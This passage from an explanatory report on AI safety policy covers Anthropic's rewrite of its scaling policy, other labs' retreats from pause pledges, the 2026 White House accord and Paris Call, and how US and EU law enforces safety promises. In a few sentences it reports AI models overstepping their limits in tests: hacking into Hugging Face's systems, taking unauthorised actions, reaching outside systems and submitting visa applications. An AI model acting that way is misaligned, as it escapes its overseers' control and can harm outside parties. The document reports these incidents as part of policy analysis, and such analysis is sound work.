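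- Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Trust request an outside review and gave it the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

The second of these matters most, because Anthropic's executives no longer have sole control over when outsiders see a report.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 included two conditional promises to delay and a weaker promise to keep up with competitors' safeguards.

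| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
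| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises do not cover a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model. Anthropic must match its rivals' safety measures before going ahead if both can show that they have contained the risk. It has made no promise to wait if only one can. Yet when Anthropic rewrote the policy, it said it was preparing for this kind of race.

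Anthropic would also have to judge how close its competitors were and how well they had protected their models. It admitted that it would often lack the information needed to do so.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company pauses alone, it may only let the least careful set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to plan for.

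The argument needs an estimate of how much Anthropic's own progress pushes its competitors to go faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that leading the field helps the company spread good practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A pause by Anthropic alone might therefore slow competitors somewhat, though nobody knows by how much.

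Anthropic's second reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

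The ambiguity alone didn't require Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. When in doubt about earlier thresholds, it had added the safeguards as a precaution. But adding the safeguards might not be possible at higher levels. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible", so a company that committed to that standard might have to pause indefinitely.

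Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy also gave Anthropic a bad incentive. As Williams and Freund summarise the point, a company that faces severe consequences for crossing a threshold has a reason to deny that it has crossed one. The decision about Opus 4.6 was borderline, so such a bias could easily have affected it, but this doesn't show that it did.

The third reason was political. Anthropic had expected governments to act by the time models reached the higher thresholds. Instead, it wrote, government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress in Washington. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of its own policy.

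### Was it a broken promise?

In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. The best evidence for this is how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. Hubinger also cited the commitment to define what would halt scaling beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached that level, which is essentially the promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025.

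Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound the company. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and its estimate had fallen to about 0% by the time of Mowshowitz's post.

Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that version 2.0 explicitly allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went first. Mowshowitz replied that the clause had read like a provision for emergencies. The clause also applied only if a rival had reached dangerous capabilities first or was about to, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic reach them first unless it has a clear lead.

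Anthropic probably acted within its rights, judging by the policy's wording alone. But several of its employees had presented the policy as binding, and the company benefited from the trust that created. Williams and Freund reach a similar view and note that Anthropic did not correct the impression.

Few of the critics Mowshowitz quoted wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for making the promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". He added that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of what the company did.

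### GovAI's gains and losses

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. Their greatest concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of the pause promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will not provoke the same reaction if it admits a high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway.

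They also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's retreat to justify weakening their own promises, without becoming more transparent in return. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing its most capable models. They argued that if regulation was the only solution to the collective problem, the company should also have been pushing harder for it.

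They did, however, value the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought losing the promise was a smaller loss than others did. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and concluded that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how its rivals responded.

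That argument seems right if Anthropic was sure to break its promise. It is less persuasive if the promise might still have changed a decision, because safety staff could cite it when they argued for more time, even if a pause was unlikely.

### Other companies' retreats

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, was updated to let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic's rewrite therefore cannot have caused OpenAI's change, though version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause.

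In July 2026, the radio programme *Here & Now* reported a finding from the Future of Life Institute's latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a conditional one, OpenAI had its rival clause, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The Institute says less about what Meta changed.

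One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others objected to the principle the companies now shared, that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Under this principle, every developer could avoid strict application as long as the others did too.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These views could well have affected the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

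### Pauses without a promise

Within weeks of the review, two of the four companies paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

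Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, linked the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that the teams Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

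These pauses are evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes stop training for safety reasons. But a misbehaving model is a more obvious warning than an ambiguous test result, and the old policy was meant to make Anthropic stop before anything went wrong.

On 18 November 2026, a statement backed by the Future of Life Institute called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the dropped promise to pause, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Amodei defended the company's record in the essay of 30 November, writing that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

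In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic would slow down further by waiting until at least January to begin the first stage of training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported a six-week delay and said more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

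The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because their investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts the prediction and treats version 3.0 as confirming it. A one-day rise in the share price cannot refute the argument, but it suggests that investors may tolerate a short delay.

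Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended and costly period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" but rejected stopping or pausing AI development as a whole, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can decide when it ends. The 2023 policy would have tied both to safeguards described in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, around the time the training delay could end.

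## The 2026 pledges and the laws that make promises binding

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because no law required it to keep the original. AI developers are equally free to rewrite the pledges they made to governments in the autumn of 2026. By then, however, California and the European Union could fine developers over their safety conduct, and the American consumer-protection agency was investigating two of them.

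### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside computer systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

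The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
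2. empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that problems are fixed
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this, receiving the reports and ensuring that problems are fixed

The outside audit is the most important addition. In 2023 all of these companies except xAI promised the White House that they would red-team their models, but they did not promise to let an outsider check their whole system of controls.

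The auditor must check whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company designs a weak filter that works as designed, the auditor can truthfully give the company a clean report. Responsible Care's auditors had a similarly limited task, and researchers found that their audits had no clear effect.

The four points also do not specify who may act as an auditor or how much the auditor may see. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Under the signed text, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them.

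The companies did not promise to delay or withhold a dangerous model. The document set no deadlines or penalties and named nobody to enforce it. It did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into models this complex, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That complexity is a reason to want expert auditors, which the accord provides, but not a reason to spare a company any consequence if an auditor finds something wrong.

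Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a start. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that developers were "moving together as one", which suggests a better argument for a joint pledge. A company that pays for audits and fixes is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and six large rivals accepted the same duties on the same day. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

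The libertarian Cato Institute also gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the radio network NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

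Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a clear division of responsibilities and a requirement to fix whatever the testers found.

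The accord partly meets her demands. The board committee has to see that problems are fixed, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. But a director who ignores a bad report breaks only a voluntary promise, and outsiders may never learn of it.

A strong federal law was probably not a realistic alternative to the accord in September. Trump opposed one, and the Speaker of the House said consensus had been elusive. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The accord is better than no federal action, but it could also do harm if it gives lawmakers a reason to wait.

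### Deadlines arrive in December

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force took charge of the accord in October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It set up a working group on the accord and planned a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules.

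The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026) lists them, based on a White House statement, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

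| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

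The dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal will be informative. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

Most of the deadlines in the 2026 pledges are for starting work. A company can meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it gives the auditor nothing to examine until the summer. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no date for finishing an audit or for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

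Reports differed on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one. Without a known consequence, the dates are no more binding than the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, which Mistral missed.

### The Paris Call and who stayed away

On 9 November, between the signing and the deadlines, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies joined them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and the list of signatories.

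The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results. In this respect the Paris Call is better than the White House accord, under which companies can keep their audit reports internal. The signatories accepted the principle that national authorities should oversee compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation.

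The United States, China and Britain had not signed the declaration when it came out, and neither had Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both the declaration and the White House accord.

The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so the signatories had no shared target to miss in its first month. The declaration remained open to new endorsements.

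A third pledge followed in early December. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The companies promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles were binding.

### Laws that hold a company to its own words

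Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion publishes a safety framework containing this promise: "If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, we will delay its release until outside experts confirm that our filters work." In March, tests show that a new model could give such help. The experts need until May to check the filters. A rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model in April. It earns an extra $50 million by not waiting, and nobody is harmed.

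A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks its reputation and perhaps some customers. Its legal position depends on where it operates.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The invented company has broken its own framework, so the state's attorney general could sue it for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even though the release caused no harm.

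SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the company might commit a second violation if it told the public that it had followed its framework. But two maximum penalties would total $2 million, or 4% of what the company gained by releasing early, and a company that cared only about money would pay them. The lawsuit might worry the company more, since it would have to defend its safety decisions in court.

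The attorney general could also begin with the developer's own published disclosures. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, by the time it releases a new frontier model. Google would have had trouble defending the three-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card under this rule, unless it could show that it had made the model available mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.

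New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to the company's records could discover that the outside experts had not finished their work in April, while California's attorney general might never find out if the published summary was vague enough.

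### A regulator with duties of its own

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a company has promised anything. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before the duties began.

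If the hypothetical company released its model in Europe, the Commission would ask whether the company had adequately assessed and reduced the risk of biological weapons. The broken promise would be useful evidence, because the company had judged that it needed outside confirmation. But the Commission would have to show that the company breached a duty under the Act. If the company's own tests of the filters were thorough, it might have complied with the law even though it broke its promise.

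The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be $300 million, six times what it gained. The early release would lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was greater than one in six. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the company more than a fine.

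The Act also applies to companies that refuse to make promises. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, but it must still meet the Act's requirements for the models it offers in Europe.

### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a law that long predates AI to act against companies that mislead consumers, so it does not need a rule about biological weapons or frontier models. Since 1983, FTC policy has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

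In the invented case, the FTC could point out that the company left the promise on its website when it released the model that broke it. The company could answer that customers bought the model for its abilities and never read the safety framework, and that it made the promise intending to keep it. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had used the promise in its advertising or quoted it to hospitals and banks choosing a supplier.

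The FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order forbidding the company from repeating the deception, then seek a civil penalty if the company breaks the order. The maximum set in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so the total can grow quickly when many customers are affected. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

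The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The subpoenas do not show that either company deceived anyone, or that the FTC will treat a safety framework as a promise to consumers.

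The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that manages the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He therefore knows what the six companies promised, and he leads an agency that could test whether a broken promise was deceptive. But Duball noted that Trump did not name the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors using AI.

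### If the company rewrites the promise first

Now suppose the company changes its framework in March to read, "We will normally seek outside confirmation of our filters, taking competitors' conduct into account." It then releases the same model in April, with the same tests unfinished.

Anthropic probably complied with California law when it withdrew its promise to pause, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law does not forbid that kind of change. Developers may change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30-day period could even let a company drop a promise from its framework, release a model and only then tell the public.

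The publication rule still has some value because a company that deletes a commitment has to give a reason that journalists, customers and its own staff can examine. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had deleted commitments without a clear explanation. An Illinois auditor might also draw attention to a deletion, but could hardly accuse the company of breaking a commitment that no longer applied.

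Rewriting the framework would help the company much less in Europe. The model would be just as capable and the filters just as uncertain, so the Commission could still ask whether the company had reduced the risk. If the company has signed the code of practice, it also has to send its updated framework to the regulator.

The FTC's position would depend on who had relied on the old promise. New customers who saw only the revised version would have little basis for complaint, but customers who had signed a long contract because of the original wording would have a better case. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, after the company changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old one. A court may not accept the comparison, because a safety promise about future models differs from a promise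 about data already collected.

### Enforcing a promise or setting a minimum

SB 53 mostly holds a company to the framework it wrote itself. The law specifies subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and security, but largely lets the company decide how strict to be. Stelling and colleagues observed in 2025 that new laws increasingly relied on these frameworks to hold companies to account. They also gave the frameworks low scores, so even perfect enforcement of a typical one would require little of the company.

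This approach can also discourage good promises. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks a commitment to wait for outside experts, but not one that said only that it "may consider" waiting. Lawyers will notice the difference when they review the next version. The risk is modest while the maximum penalty is $1 million, but a higher penalty would give companies more reason to write vaguely.

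A legal minimum avoids this problem because a company can't lower it by editing its own document. It also applies to developers that never made the promise. The European limits on chemicals in clothing are legal minimums, but no laboratory test can show whether a developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of a biological attack, so the EU's minimum for AI is a general duty. How strict that duty is will depend on what the Commission accepts and what the courts uphold.

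New York's legislators also tried to set a minimum standard for releases. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Under the original version, the invented company would have had to defend its April release regardless of what its framework said.

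The White House accord could become a legal minimum if Congress codified it. Every large developer would then need an outside auditor and a board committee, and could not avoid these requirements by withdrawing its signature. But if Congress copied the current text, the auditor would still check only whether the controls worked as the company intended. To make the hypothetical company wait until May, Congress would have to add a rule about when a model may be released.
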